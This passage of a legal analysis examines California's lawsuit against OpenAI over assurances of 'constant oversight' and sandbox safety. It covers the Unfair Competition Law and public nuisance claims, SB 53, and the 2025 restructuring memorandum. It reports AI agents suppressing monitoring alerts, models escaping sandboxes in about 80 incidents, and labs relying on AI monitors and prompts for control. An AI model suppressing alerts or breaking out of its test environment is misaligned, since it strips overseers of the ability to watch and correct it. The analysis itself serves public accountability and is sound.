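The state's evidence is strongest against the claim of "constant oversight", because that claim is factual and the company's own records should show who was watching. OpenAI could still argue that staff looked at the June alert and misjudged it, so oversight existed but failed. That defence would be weaker if the state found alerts that nobody had opened.

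The evidence on monitoring has a timing problem. A statement has to be misleading when the company makes it, and OpenAI's report on agents that suppressed alerts came out in October. The state would need to show that when OpenAI gave its assurance, it already knew of the weakness or had no basis for the assurance. The Associated Press says Bonta also cites a later OpenAI research report, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. That general finding is weak evidence that a particular assurance was false.

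One escape through an unknown flaw doesn't prove that OpenAI had misdescribed its sandboxes, since a careful company could have one too. The 80 incidents would be much better evidence if most were escapes and OpenAI repeated its assurance after the early ones. The missing dates matter so much to the state because they would help show whether OpenAI repeated the assurance after those escapes.

Whether the July test contradicted the last assurance depends on which models the assurance covered. The state accepts that OpenAI puts safeguards into its publicly released models. If the assurance covered only those models, removing the filters in the test didn't contradict it. If it promised safeguards at every stage of development, the test is hard to reconcile with it.

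OpenAI's public reply deals mostly with its conduct since July. Pusateri lists a technical report, an independent report, notices to affected organisations and stronger safeguards. He also says the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. KPBS reported that Anthropic and Meta have both said their systems broke into places they shouldn't have. According to Johnson, METR has told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on prompts to restrain them. Pusateri's complaint about Bonta's choice of defendant may be fair, but it wouldn't normally excuse a company for misdescribing its own tests.

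### Why the suit rests on general laws

IBTimes UK reports that the suit makes two claims, one under the Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance. The complaint's caption cites those two laws but not SB 53, and neither the Associated Press nor CBS News mentions SB 53 in its account of the suit.

SB 53 could still matter, because the Unfair Competition Law lets the state sue over violations of other laws. The introduction alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". If the Preparedness Framework was OpenAI's frontier AI framework under SB 53, the missing monitoring could violate both laws.

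Bonta has several possible reasons for not leading with the newer law. Its definition of a critical safety incident explains why he might avoid claiming that OpenAI failed to report the attack. But the definition can't be the whole explanation, because he would not need a reportable incident to sue over a broken framework or a false statement about catastrophic risk.

The good-faith exception better explains the claims about misleading statements. OpenAI could say that it honestly believed its sandbox was secure and was wrong because of an unknown flaw. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state doesn't have to rebut that argument. But the exception wouldn't have stopped Bonta from suing under SB 53 over the framework, so it can't be the whole explanation either.

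SB 53's start date may have mattered too. The law took effect in January 2026, but the state says OpenAI has repeatedly reassured the public while warning of AI-powered attacks for nearly a decade. The Unfair Competition Law lets the state rely on statements up to four years old.

The remedies are probably the main reason. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices. The two general laws allow such injunctions, but SB 53 offers only a fine. The state also seeks restitution, abatement (removal of the nuisance), and the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct.

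The fines alone would favor SB 53. The state seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, and it has named two defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If the court treated each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000. It would take 200 violations by both defendants to equal the maximum fine for a single violation of SB 53. The total could grow if the court counted every customer who saw a misleading statement, or if the state replaced some of its 100 unnamed "Doe" defendants with other OpenAI companies. The Alabama Attorney General's Office addressed its *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) to one such company, OpenAI OpCo, LLC.

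For the nuisance claim, the state has to show a substantial and unreasonable interference with the public, but it doesn't have to prove that any statement was false. It argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value. In a 2017 lead paint case, a California appeals court required proof that the manufacturers knew of the hazard when they promoted their product. A similar requirement would explain why the complaint accuses OpenAI of "knowingly" developing dangerous models and cites the company's years of warnings. A company's honest statements about risk can become evidence against it, which gives developers a reason to write fewer of them.

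OpenAI has good arguments against this claim. Public nuisance law traditionally deals with a continuing condition, such as a polluted river, and the Hugging Face attack ended in July. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned an opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson because it thought the state had extended nuisance law too far, though that ruling doesn't bind California's courts. California's best answer is that the danger continues for as long as OpenAI tests its models in the same way. OpenAI could reply that it has since changed its testing. The judge would then need evidence about the current safeguards, and OpenAI holds that evidence.

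Bonta can still ask to add an SB 53 claim. If the one-year limit on penalties applies, he has until 21 July 2027 to sue over anything in OpenAI's first notice of the attack, and less time to sue over earlier statements.

### The 2025 restructuring agreement

Bonta already had an agreement with OpenAI that dealt with safety, though it grew out of a question about charity law. In December 2024 his office asked how OpenAI, then controlled by a non-profit, planned to move assets out of the charity as it became a more conventional business, according to The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI’s Conversion To a For-Profit Company* (2025). In October 2025 he agreed not to oppose the restructuring, and OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding with his office.

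Under the memorandum, decisions about safety and security must take priority over financial considerations. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop OpenAI from releasing a model until the company has dealt with the risks. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's. He can attend the company's board meetings and see the safety information its directors receive.

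The power to stop a release might not have prevented the July attack, because an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage. The promise to put safety first is broader, but it is probably too vague to enforce easily.

The memorandum may be more useful for finding evidence. If Kolter or the committee received reports on test environments before July, the reports would show what OpenAI's directors knew about the weaknesses. If they received none, the state could ask how the committee was supposed to oversee the company's safety practices. California's Attorney General also supervises charities and can demand their records, so he can probably request this material from the foundation without relying on consumer law or SB 53.

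Neither claim in the lawsuit is for breach of the memorandum. To bring that claim, the state would have to show that OpenAI broke a specific promise in the memorandum, and the state may not yet have the internal records to do that.

### The case since November

Bonta repeated his accusations in his 22 November newsletter, writing that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). He gave no new evidence. No answer from OpenAI, court ruling or settlement had become public by early December.

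A defendant in California normally has 30 days from service to respond to a complaint. If the state served the complaint on the day it filed, OpenAI's response would be due on 16 December, although parties often agree to extensions. OpenAI may first ask the judge to dismiss one or both claims.

A request to dismiss doesn't automatically stop the exchange of evidence in California. The state can demand documents from OpenAI, require it to answer written questions under oath, and question its employees. A judge can penalise the company if it refuses. Bonta could instead have asked a court to enforce his subpoena, but no such petition is publicly known. By suing, he may get the incident list and alert logs that OpenAI has so far withheld, but OpenAI will also get the right to question the state's evidence.
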